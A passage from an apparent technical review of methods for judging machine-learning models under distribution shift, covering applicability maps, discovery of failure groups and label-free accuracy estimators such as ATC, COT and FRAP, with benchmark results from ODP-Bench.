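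In a typical shift it found, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests that the classifier relies on baldness and lipstick to predict gender. How much accuracy it could lose depends on the limit the evaluator sets on the size of the shift. The average drop was 3.8 points with the original limit and 23 points with one four times as large. The evaluator can't determine the right limit from the data, so she has to judge how much the attributes could plausibly change.

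### The area of applicability

Ecologists often predict a quantity, such as the number of plant species, for a whole continent from a few hundred field plots. They know the climate and terrain everywhere, so they have all the deployment inputs before they make a prediction. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, use these inputs to map where a model is likely to be reliable:

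1. Scale each input variable to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in the training data, then multiply it by its importance to the model.
2. For each new location, find the distance to the nearest training point, using these weighted variables.
3. Divide by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Compute the same index for the training points themselves, and take its 95th percentile as a threshold.
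5. Remove every location above the threshold from the map. The rest is the area of applicability.

If the nearest training point is 2.46 away and training points are on average 2.29 apart, the index is 1.07. A location with the same inputs as a training point has an index of 0.

In cross-validation, the ecologist splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. In the fourth step, she uses the same folds to measure the distance from each training point to the nearest point in a different fold. The map then covers locations about as unfamiliar as those on which she tested the model.

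Meyer and Pebesma tried this on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the correct value everywhere. For one map, they trained a random forest on 50 points to predict a quantity between 0 and 1. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the size of the error (0.71). The disagreement between the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, showed a different pattern from the true errors.

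These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile because it made the error inside the area match the cross-validation error on the same 972 maps, so the match is partly a result of that choice. They also note that their simulated quantities depended closely on the inputs. When the inputs predict a quantity poorly, the model makes large errors in familiar places too, and distance from the training data explains less of the error. A high index also does not prove that a prediction is wrong, since the model may happen to be right in a place unlike any in its training data.

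The map also depends on how the ecologist splits the data for cross-validation. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma used 500 training points in 50 clusters. When random folds divided the clusters, the test points had close neighbours in the training data, and the cross-validation error was 0.021. When each cluster stayed in one fold, the error was 0.039 and the area of applicability was much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each cross-validation error was roughly right for its own area. An ecologist who applied the error from the random folds to the larger area would underestimate the error there.

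In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) mapped the number of plant species across South America. Their model's error was 24.2 species with random folds and 33.3 with folds that imitate the distances between the field plots and the rest of the continent. They also count the training points near each location, because the original index does not reflect whether a location is near one isolated plot or fifty.

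#### Importance weights in the index and in CREDS

The dissimilarity index and CREDS both give more weight to important features, but at different stages. CREDS applies the weights last, so no feature can lower the score by more than its importance. The index weights the features first and then measures distance, which has no upper limit. If two features have importances of 0.9 and 0.1, a move of nine standard deviations in the minor feature counts as much as a move of one standard deviation in the major one.

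The index also detects new combinations of familiar values. If two features always rise and fall together in training, a new input with one high and the other low is far from every training point. CREDS can miss such an input because it checks each feature separately. Meyer and Pebesma found that without the weights, the correlation between the index and the error dropped from 0.71 to 0.62.

Like CREDS, the index doesn't detect the flipped rule in the XOR example, because every deployment input there also occurs in the training data. Weighting features by importance can also hide failures. If no training plot had snow, a forest can't use snow to split the data, so snow gets an importance of zero. Both scores may then rate a snowy location as similar to the training data, even though the lack of snow in training is the reason to distrust the model there. An evaluator should check separately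 for features that hardly vary in the training data.

### Discovering groups that nobody has named

All these methods require someone to choose the attributes, inputs or alterations. Photographs often come without recorded attributes, and a failure may have a cause that nobody thought to record. Several tools therefore look for patterns in the model's errors. They use a network such as CLIP to turn each labelled image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings. They then look for groups of similar embeddings with many errors, and a person or a language model tries to identify what those images have in common.

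Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a tool of this sort, *Domino*, which clusters images with similar embeddings, labels and model predictions. They tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew the weak group. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This is better than not looking, but a model may still have weak groups even if Domino finds none.

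Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use a simpler method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. This gives a direction from easy images to hard ones, which they also use to choose extra training data. Because CLIP places sentences in the same space, they can look for captions that lie far along that direction. One direction per class works best when the errors have one main cause. If a network misreads X-rays both when they are dark and when they show a pacemaker, a single direction will mix the two.

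The descriptions are only useful if people draw the right conclusions from them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* by showing 15 participants 40 groups from two discovery tools and asking them where an object-detection model does badly. The tools helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but the participants struggled to turn a set of images into a correct hypothesis. For example, if a group of misread X-rays comes from portable scanners and also shows many patients with breathing tubes, the images alone may not reveal which of the two causes the errors.

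Some of the groups that these tools find will also be due to chance. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and its errors are scattered at random. If a tool sorts 1,000 images into 50 clusters of 20, about two clusters will contain five or more errors, so the network will appear to be at most 75% accurate on them. Tools that use the errors to form the clusters will find even more of these chance groups.

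The remedy is to write down the description and test the network on new images that fit it. If the network misreads 25 of 100 new X-rays from portable scanners, its error rate on such X-rays is probably between about 17% and 34%, well above the overall 10%. Where new examples are scarce, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* suggests using synthetic ones. In its experiments, estimates of a group's performance from synthetic data had smaller worst-case errors than estimates from the real test data, which were sometimes far off by chance. However, a generator is least reliable for groups with few real examples.

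## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled deployment data

If the second hospital sends a thousand X-rays without diagnoses, an evaluator can run the network on them and use one of several methods to estimate the network's accuracy from the probabilities it outputs. Unlabelled images alone cannot determine accuracy, so each method has to assume that something about the network's mistakes carries over from the source data.

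### Average confidence, difference of confidences and ATC

Take a network that is 80% accurate on validation data, which are labelled source examples held back from training. Its average confidence there is 0.90, and 20% of its confidences are below 0.62. On the second hospital's images, its average confidence is 0.82, and 35% of its confidences are below 0.62. Three methods that use only confidence give quite different answers:

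| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 82% |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 80% − (90% − 82%) | 72% |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 100% − 35% | 65% |

Average confidence gives the least plausible of the three estimates here. Its estimate is higher than the validation accuracy, even though confidence has dropped, because the network was already overconfident by 10 points on the source data.

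*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) found average confidence to be an unreliable estimate of accuracy and proposed difference of confidences (DoC), which takes the validation accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between the validation and deployment data. This works if the network is equally overconfident on both. Suppose it is overconfident by 10 points on the validation data, and its average confidence at a second hospital is 82%. DoC then estimates its accuracy there as 72%. If the true accuracy is 65%, the network is overconfident by 17 points at the second hospital, and the DoC estimate is 7 points too high.

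*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) gives the formula in this simple form. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025) multiplies the change in confidence by a coefficient fitted by regression. A coefficient of 1.5 would lower the estimate to 68%. But the evaluator needs labels from several shifted datasets to learn how confidence and accuracy change together under real shifts. Garg and colleagues point out that this relation can vary a lot between kinds of shift, so a coefficient fitted on blurred images may be wrong for images from a new scanner.

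Garg and colleagues proposed ATC, which needs labels only from the source data:

1. Score every validation example by the network's confidence.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of examples below it equals the network's error rate. Here the error rate is 20%, so the threshold is 0.62.
3. Score the deployment examples. The share below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which also reflects how the network spreads the remaining probability. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for three labels and an image with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 both have a confidence of 0.6. Their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second image counts as less certain.

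The threshold matches the number of errors without identifying them. The 1,000 validation images might divide like this:

| | Below 0.62 | Above 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 710 |
| Wrong | 110 | 90 |

ATC counts the 90 correct images below the threshold as errors and the 90 wrong images above it as correct, so the two mistakes cancel out. In deployment, the accuracy estimate is exact only if the two counts are still equal. It is too high if there are more wrong images above the threshold than correct ones below it.

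They would not cancel out if the network stayed as accurate on each side of the threshold as it was on the validation data. With 35% of images below 0.62, its accuracy would then be 73%, whereas ATC estimates 65%. ATC therefore gives a lower estimate than a method that assumes the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same. This probably helps in practice, because networks are often more overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that the deployment data have their own correct threshold, and that the evidence that the source threshold works well is only empirical.

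### A group that the network gets confidently wrong

All three methods fail if the network is confident about images that it misclassifies. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 new images come from a scanner that prints a small mark in the corner, and the network has learned to treat similar marks as a sign of pneumonia. It classifies only 40 of these images correctly, but its confidence is 0.97 on all 200. On the other 800, its accuracy and confidences are the same as on the validation data.

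| | Validation data | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 91.4% |
| DoC | 80% | 81.4% |
| ATC | 80% | 84% |

Accuracy falls by 12 points, but all three estimates rise. Correcting the confidences with a temperature fitted on source data doesn't fix this, because those data contain no images on which the mark is misleading. The marked images get the same confidences as easy images would, so the evaluator needs evidence other than confidence to tell them apart.

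### Stability under small changes

One possible indicator of accuracy is neighbourhood invariance, the share of images on which the network keeps its answer after a small change that doesn't affect the correct label, such as a slight rotation. If the rotation changes the answer on 12% of the images, at least one of the two answers is wrong for each of those images. The average error rate on the original and rotated images is therefore at least 6%. To get an estimate rather than a minimum, the evaluator has to measure invariance and accuracy on labelled datasets and fit a line relating the two. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work in which the effect of transforming the images reliably predicted performance on vision tasks.

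A network's answers can also be stable but wrong, as when it answers "healthy" for every image. A slight rotation leaves the scanner's mark intact, so a network that relies on the mark would probably misclassify the rotated images in the same way.

### Comparing predicted and expected label shares

Comparing the shares of predicted and true labels can reveal errors even when the network is confident. If half the patients have pneumonia and the network diagnoses it in 80% of all patients, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong. Lu and colleagues call the difference between predicted and true label shares pseudo-label shift. On distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and a related collection, they found that average confidence was further from the true accuracy when this difference was larger.

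Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assigns a label to every deployment image so that the label shares match those of the source data. Assigning a label costs 1 minus the probability that the network gives to it. COT finds the cheapest assignment overall, and the average cost is the estimated error. (Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost.)

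For example, suppose half the source images show pneumonia, and the network diagnoses it in eight of ten new images. Its confidence is 0.9 on all ten. COT has to relabel three of them:

| Images | Network's answer | Assigned label | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 0.1 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Healthy | 0.9 |
| 2 | Healthy | Healthy | 0.1 |

The average cost is 0.34, so the estimated accuracy is 66%. If every image could keep the network's own label, the average cost would be 0.1 and the estimate would be 90%, the same as average confidence. Matching the label shares never lowers the cost, so COT never gives a higher estimate than average confidence.

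COT requires the label shares to be about the same in deployment, which Lu and colleagues consider true of most natural shifts. Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH were far apart, at 34.2% and 1.2%. Even if a network read every NIH image correctly with full confidence, COT using the Mount Sinai shares would estimate an error rate of 33%. An evaluator who knows the deployment hospital's pneumonia rate from its records can use that rate instead.

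COT also misses errors in opposite directions that cancel out. It would detect a problem if the network diagnosed pneumonia in nearly all the marked images. But if the network missed as many cases as it wrongly diagnosed, the label shares would be correct and COT would not relabel anything.

A variant called COTT sets a threshold on the individual costs instead of averaging them, because a few very high costs can distort the average. ATC treats confidences in much the same way. Lu and colleagues tested both COT and COTT on eleven datasets and report errors up to three times smaller than with earlier methods. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, but *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), the earlier paper on COT, found that batches of 2,000 were enough. It also acknowledges that COT rests mostly on heuristics and observation.

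### Matrix norms

Another way to use the predicted labels is to put all the network's probabilities in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each label, and reduce the table to one number. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, recommend the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values (a standard measure of how much it varies in each independent direction). They divide it by its largest possible value. With four images and two labels, it behaves like this:

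| Network's answers | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| Certain, two images for each label | 1 |
| 80% confident, two images for each label | 0.80 |
| Certain, all four images for the same label | 0.71 |
| Undecided on every image | 0.50 |

The score falls when the network's predictions are low in confidence or concentrated on one label. MaNo, another norm in the comparison, raises each entry to the fourth power and sums the results. It responds to confidence but cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the third, because the sum does not depend on which column the large entries are in.

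Deng and colleagues tested how closely such scores follow a model's accuracy across many shifted datasets, using R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line explains. The average R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT, 0.891 for ATC and 0.865 for DoC. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. For ConvNeXt, a modern network, on distorted ImageNet photographs, ATC had an R² of 0.409, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm.

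Even when a score has a high R² with accuracy, the evaluator needs labelled shifted datasets to fit a line that converts the score into an accuracy estimate for her model. This line can differ between models, so a nuclear norm of 0.8 may go with an accuracy of 60% for one model and 75% for another. Deng and colleagues fitted their line on artificial distortions and found that several natural datasets lay close to it.

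They also used the scores to rank different models on the same dataset. ATC's ranking was almost perfect on a new set of ImageNet photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.939 for the nuclear norm. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, the correlation was 0.111 for ATC, 0.046 for DoC and 0.772 for the nuclear norm. Choosing a tumour model by its ATC score would therefore have been little better than choosing at random, despite ATC's success with ordinary photographs.

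The nuclear norm has its own problem in medicine because it is higher when labels are equally common. A network that reads every image correctly with full confidence would score 0.99 at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate and 0.78 at NIH's. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy even in severely unbalanced datasets.

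### Why distances between datasets do poorly

All these methods use the network's outputs rather than the distance between the new images and the source images. Guillory and colleagues found that common distances between datasets estimate accuracy poorly. Deng and colleagues cite their work when they warn that the correlation between distance and accuracy is often inconsistent.

A distance measures how much the inputs have changed, not whether the change affects the model's accuracy. If the second hospital's images are all slightly brighter, they may be far from the source images by many measures even though the network is just as accurate on them. A small mark in the corner hardly changes the average distance, but in the example above it caused 160 errors. CREDS, itself a kind of distance, has the same weakness. DoC avoids part of the problem because confidence depends on both the images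 and the model.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot several models' accuracy on source data against their accuracy on a shifted dataset, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) credits Miller and co-authors with naming this pattern "accuracy on the line". If the line holds, an evaluator can use it to predict a new model's accuracy in deployment from its accuracy on source data.

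The fit is usually better after a probit transformation, which turns a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, and the probit of 90% is 1.28. The line is then

probit(deployment accuracy) = slope × probit(source accuracy) + intercept.

If the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on source data has a deployment probit of 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, which corresponds to 78% accuracy. A model on the same line with 80% accuracy on source data drops to 63%, so the first model loses 12 points and the second loses 17.

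To find the slope and intercept, the evaluator needs labels from the second hospital for models that she has already tested there. She doesn't need them if the models also show agreement on the line, which Mattioli and colleagues attribute to Baek and co-authors. Agreement is the share of images on which two models give the same answer, so it requires no diagnoses. When both patterns hold, the agreement of pairs of models follows the same line as their accuracy. For example:

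| Pair of models | Agreement on source data | Agreement at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92% | 82% |
| A and C | 85% | 70% |
| B and C | 80% | 63% |

After the probit transformation, these three points lie close to a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. If model A has 90% accuracy on source data, the evaluator can estimate that its accuracy at the second hospital is 78%, without using any diagnoses from there.

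Some researchers use the agreement between two models directly as the accuracy estimate, without using the line. Like the method of Chen and colleagues, this fails when the models share mistakes, for example if both have learned to treat the scanner's mark as a sign of pneumonia.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Evaluate* that ATC and DoC need refitting for every new model, which takes a lot of work when new models appear constantly. Their software, MetaEvaluator, learns from reference models whose accuracy on many artificially shifted datasets is known, then adapts to a new model. It covers image classifiers and programs that translate questions into database queries. Its estimates rely on the new model losing accuracy in the same way as the reference models.

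### When the line misleads

The line can slope downwards. Suppose several networks combine two signs of pneumonia. One is a real shadow that gives the right answer on 80% of images everywhere. The other is a mark that gives the right answer on 95% of source images but only 50% of deployment images. The networks differ in how many images they decide by the mark:

| Images decided by the mark | Source accuracy | Deployment accuracy |
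|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 87.5% | 65% |
| All | 95% | 50% |

The network with the best test score does worst in deployment. Measuring agreement between networks doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, because two networks that rely entirely on the mark agree on every image in both the test set and deployment.

Noisy labels can have a similar effect when the mistakes correlate with an irrelevant feature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 source images show healthy patients on portable scanners, and the labellers wrongly marked all 100 as pneumonia. A network that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 90% on these labels. A network that does the same, except that it answers "pneumonia" for every portable scan, could score 100%. If the second hospital's labels are correct and 30% of its images show healthy patients on portable scanners, the first network scores 100% there and the second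 network 70%. Labelling more source images in the same way would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

Mattioli and colleagues found a case in which the line was illusory. They trained models on California census data to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on data from four other states and Puerto Rico. They trained 934 configurations from seven families of models on the original table, and the same configurations on embeddings from each of four language models. To produce the embeddings, they turned each person's record into a sentence and ran it through the language model.

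Many models trained on the embeddings collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. All models that collapse to the same answer therefore have identical accuracy, and their points coincide in the plot. In one combination of model family, language model and state, about 62% of the configurations collapsed in both the source and the deployment data.

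Such a cluster can produce a high R² by itself. Suppose 60 models have collapsed to 60% source accuracy and 55% deployment accuracy. Another 40 average 78% and 70%, with an independent random spread of 2 points in each. Source accuracy does not predict differences in deployment accuracy among the 40 working models, but R² for all 100 is about 0.95 because a line through two distant clusters fits well.

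A collapsed model can still have high accuracy. Most people in the Puerto Rico data earn less than $50,000, so models that gave this answer for everyone seemed to be among the best. Mattioli and colleagues partly corrected this by using the F1 score averaged over both classes, which penalises a model for missing an entire class, but the misleading correlations remained. An evaluator should therefore look at the plot and remove collapsed models before fitting a line. This matters for agreement too, because two models with the same constant answer agree 100% of the time, and the probit of 100% is infinite.

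A line that holds for one representation of the data may fail for another. In one case, models trained on the original table followed a line, but the corresponding models trained on embeddings did not. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* argues that adapting models to the unlabelled deployment data strengthens these linear patterns. Mattioli and colleagues tried this with 288 adapted models and found no improvement on their census data.

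### Calibrating each class separately

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues calibrate each class separately, and not only with temperatures. Their tool, MOVAL, can also give every predicted class its own DoC correction or ATC threshold. The following example applies this to ATC for a network whose validation results are unbalanced:

| Network's answer | Validation images | Wrong | Below a single threshold |
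|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 900 | 90 (10%) | 54 (6%) |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 4 (4%) | 40 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 94 | 94 |

The single threshold gives the right total even though the network is overconfident when it answers "healthy" and underconfident when it answers "pneumonia". Suppose the network gives each answer for 500 of 1,000 deployment images, with the same accuracy and confidence for each answer as before. The single threshold then gives an estimate of 30 + 200 = 230 errors, or 77% accuracy. The network actually makes 50 + 20 = 70 errors, so its accuracy is 93%. Separate thresholds, set so that 10% of "healthy" answers and 4% of "pneumonia" answers fall below them, give the correct figure.

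Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a network on one collection of skin-lesion photographs and estimated its accuracy on seven collections from other institutions. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points:

| Method | One setting for all classes | A setting for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with temperature scaling | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| DoC | 15.3 | 15.1 |
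| ATC | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| ATC with temperature scaling | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Separate settings helped ATC but made almost no difference to the other two methods. Raw confidence was off by 20.8 points. The best result, 3.9 points, came from MOVAL's ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several calibrated methods. ATC with a single threshold, a much simpler method, was off by 4.9 points when it used the energy score, which is calculated from the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. This difference is too small to show that the ensemble is better, given seven collections and a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points for each method. The ensemble also combines different methods for different tasks, so a hospital with a new task has to choose its own combination.

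The estimates are less accurate for the measures that matter most in diagnosis. Over three classification tasks, the ensemble's estimates were off on average by 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision (the share of positive answers that are right). If a hospital needs a sensitivity of at least 90%, an estimate of 92% with a typical error of 16 points is of little help. The tool's estimates were better for networks that outline organs and lesions in MRI scans. Its estimates of the F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct outline, were off by 3.4 points for two-dimensional outlines and 7.7 for three-dimensional ones, about half the error of the best earlier method.

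MOVAL still assumes that settings chosen on source data remain right in deployment. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed it for changes in how a hospital acquires images, such as a new scanner. They advise users to check that the labelling standard has not changed and that the patients come from similar populations. MOVAL tolerates changes in class shares better than methods with a single setting. But when they tested a network on images from only its two rarest classes, separate settings reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

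Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend about 60 labelled validation examples per class. At NIH's pneumonia rate, that would take about 5,000 source images. For rarer classes, users can let several classes share a setting. They also advise checking a small labelled sample if the confidence scores give very different estimates, because this may be a sign of a more severe shift.

### Consulting a foundation model

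An evaluator can also compare the network's answers with those of a foundation model, a large model that has learned from broad data and may not share the network's shortcuts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, do this with a method called FRAP:

1. Run the network and a foundation model such as CLIP on the unlabelled deployment images.
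2. Adjust CLIP's temperature until its probabilities are as close as possible to the network's on average. CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal for all labels, so they would otherwise be hard to compare.
3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Multiply the network's probability for each label by the averaged probability for that label, and add up the results. A low score means that the network's answer has weak support.
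5. Choose a threshold on validation data as in ATC, and count the deployment images below it as errors.

Suppose the car's classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a photograph contains a pedestrian. The score is 0.78 if CLIP gives 0.8, but falls to 0.56 if CLIP gives 0.2. A confident wrong answer can therefore fall below the threshold, as long as CLIP classifies the photograph correctly.

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared FRAP with earlier methods on 18 sets of test conditions, using models at different stages of training. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, over all 18 and for four of them:

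| Method | All 18 | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | Living-17 animals, natural shifts | FMoW satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
| DoC | 12.7 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 22.4 | 3.6 |
| Agreement between models | 14.9 | 25.1 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 6.0 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| COT | 7.7 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
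| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

FRAP has the lowest average error, but it leads COTT by only 0.2 points, and the ranking changes from one dataset to the next. FRAP is far ahead on CIFAR-10, which shows everyday objects of the kind CLIP handles well. On MNIST its error is 12.4 points, six times that of plain average confidence. ATC is better than both transport methods on satellite images but worse than both on CIFAR-100 with artificial distortions. An evaluator can choose a method by average error alone only if her data resemble the whole mixture of datasets.

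Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced CLIP with random probabilities, and the average error rose only to 8.1 points. This is close to ATC's 8.5, which makes sense because a random reference adds little information to the network's own confidence. The information from CLIP therefore seems to account for about 1.6 points of the improvement. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave a larger error of 10.3 points, so combining CLIP with the network is more useful than using CLIP alone.

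The temperature adjustment is less clearly useful. Compared with a fixed temperature, it lowered the average error from 6.6 to 6.5 points with CLIP but raised it from 5.7 to 7.3 with SigLIP, a similar foundation model. SigLIP with a fixed temperature was the best version of FRAP in the paper, but Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend a different one.

None of their datasets is medical. They acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the foundation model generalises, and a general model trained on few chest X-rays may add little to the Mount Sinai network. A model trained on X-rays from many hospitals would be a more promising reference, as long as it did not rely on the same marks.

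## Checking the estimate and deciding whether to deploy

Before relying on an accuracy estimate for the second hospital, an evaluator needs to know how often the estimation method has worked on similar shifts. Researchers usually test their own methods on datasets they chose, so a shared benchmark is more informative. ODP-Bench (Yu and colleagues, October 2025) tests ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets.

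### How often the estimators work

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by each method's score and compared this ranking with the models' ranking by true accuracy. They call a method effective on a dataset if the rank correlation is above 0.7. If scores and accuracies both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.7 means that the method picks the better of two randomly chosen models about 75% of the time. A correlation of 0.95 raises this to about 90%.

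The table shows ten of the datasets, with the correlations for three of the better methods:

| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods, of 10 | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial distortions | 9 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial distortions, strongest level | 4 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 |
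| DomainNet | Style, such as photographs or sketches | 2 | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.874 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital supplying tissue images | 2 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 |
| TerraInc | Location of wildlife cameras | 0 | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land backgrounds | 1 | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.883 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0 | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 |
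| CheXpert | Only X-rays of ill women | 1 | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 |

Yu and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that current methods do well on artificial distortions and generally fail on natural shifts. Only two methods were effective on TinyImageNet-C, another set of artificial distortions, while nine were effective on the natural photographs in NICO++. They suggest NICO++ is easy because changing the background alters the inputs much more than the relation between input and label. The severity of the distortions may matter too, since they used only the strongest level for the two ImageNet collections, and found that at least one method, neighbourhood invariance, gets worse as distortions get stronger. The cutoff of 0.7 also excludes some near misses, such as ATC's 0.669 on iWildCam.

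Counting each method's successes across all the datasets gives this ranking:

| Method | Datasets on which it is effective | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20 of 29 | −0.637 |
| ATC | 19 of 29 | −0.095 |
| COTT | 18 of 29 | −0.883 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 15 of 27 | −0.786 |
| Nuclear norm | 7 of 29 | −0.779 |
| Dispersion score | 7 of 29 | −0.850 |
| COT | 7 of 29 | −0.960 |
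| DoC | 5 of 29 | −0.752 |
| MaNo | 4 of 29 | −0.472 |
| Energy (MDE) | 0 of 29 | −0.888 |

ATC was sometimes useless, but it never ranked the models clearly backwards. COTT was effective almost as often as ATC, but ranked the models in nearly reverse order on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. ATC would therefore be safer for an evaluator who cannot check a method beforehand.

The dispersion score was the only method that worked on the CheXpert X-rays, with a correlation of 0.782. It groups images by the network's answers and measures how far apart the groups are in the network's internal features. It would be a poor general choice because its correlation was −0.850 on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or harmless.

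A method's success also depends on how the models were trained. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, COTT's correlation was 0.636 for ordinary training and 0.831 for training on blends of pairs of images. ATC worked better on models first trained without class labels than on those first trained with them, while agreement worked best on models first trained with labels. A method that works well for one hospital's network may not work for a network trained differently, even on the same images.

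### Why shortcuts reverse the ranking

In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, so a model can do well by using sex as a shortcut. Yu and colleagues explain that such models classify blond men as not blond, and do so with high confidence. Consider two models on 100 photographs of blond men:

| What the model relies on | Correct | Average confidence |
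|---|---|---|
| Mostly sex | 20 | 0.95 |
| Mostly hair | 80 | 0.85 |

Ranking models by average confidence puts the worse model first. The more a model relies on the shortcut, the more confidently it makes the mistakes it causes, so the ranking of a whole set of models can be reversed.

COT and COTT also have a problem with this dataset because they assume that the test set has the same label shares as the source data. Every test photograph shows a blond man, so the correct label is always "blond". Suppose that 15% of the source photographs show blond people, and that two models always answer with full confidence. One recognises 80 of the 100 blond men and the other recognises 30. COT changes answers until only 15 are "blond", so it changes 65 of the first model's answers and 15 of the second's. It therefore estimates accuracies of 35% and 85%, when the true figures are 80% and 30%. The Waterbirds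 and CheXpert test sets also have only one correct label, which probably explains much of the strongly negative correlations for both methods. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about label shares may be the cause.

Yu and colleagues tested five other methods on each of the seven categories of PACS to separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of having a single label. Each category's test set also has only one correct label, but no strong shortcut. The average correlation of the five methods ranged from 0.637 to 0.786 across the categories. The same methods averaged 0.28 on CelebA, 0.29 on Waterbirds and −0.50 on CheXpert. A single label is therefore not enough to make these five methods fail. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of shortcuts, because PACS differs from the other collections in many other ways. It also leaves out COT and COTT.

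The results for these three datasets are less precise than they look. Each set has 30 models, but these are five copies each of six combinations of design and initial training. A method that happens to put the six combinations in the wrong order will get most of the 30 models wrong. The CelebA test set also contains only 180 photographs, so the true ranking is uncertain when models perform similarly.

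### What a rank correlation leaves out

Estimates that are all 30 points too high can still rank the models perfectly. ODP-Bench therefore provides little evidence about whether the hospital can trust an estimate of 90%.

It also doesn't test whether a method can predict where a given model will do worst. A score can answer that question correctly and still fail to rank the models at each site:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
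|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Model A: score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model B: accuracy | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| Model B: score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

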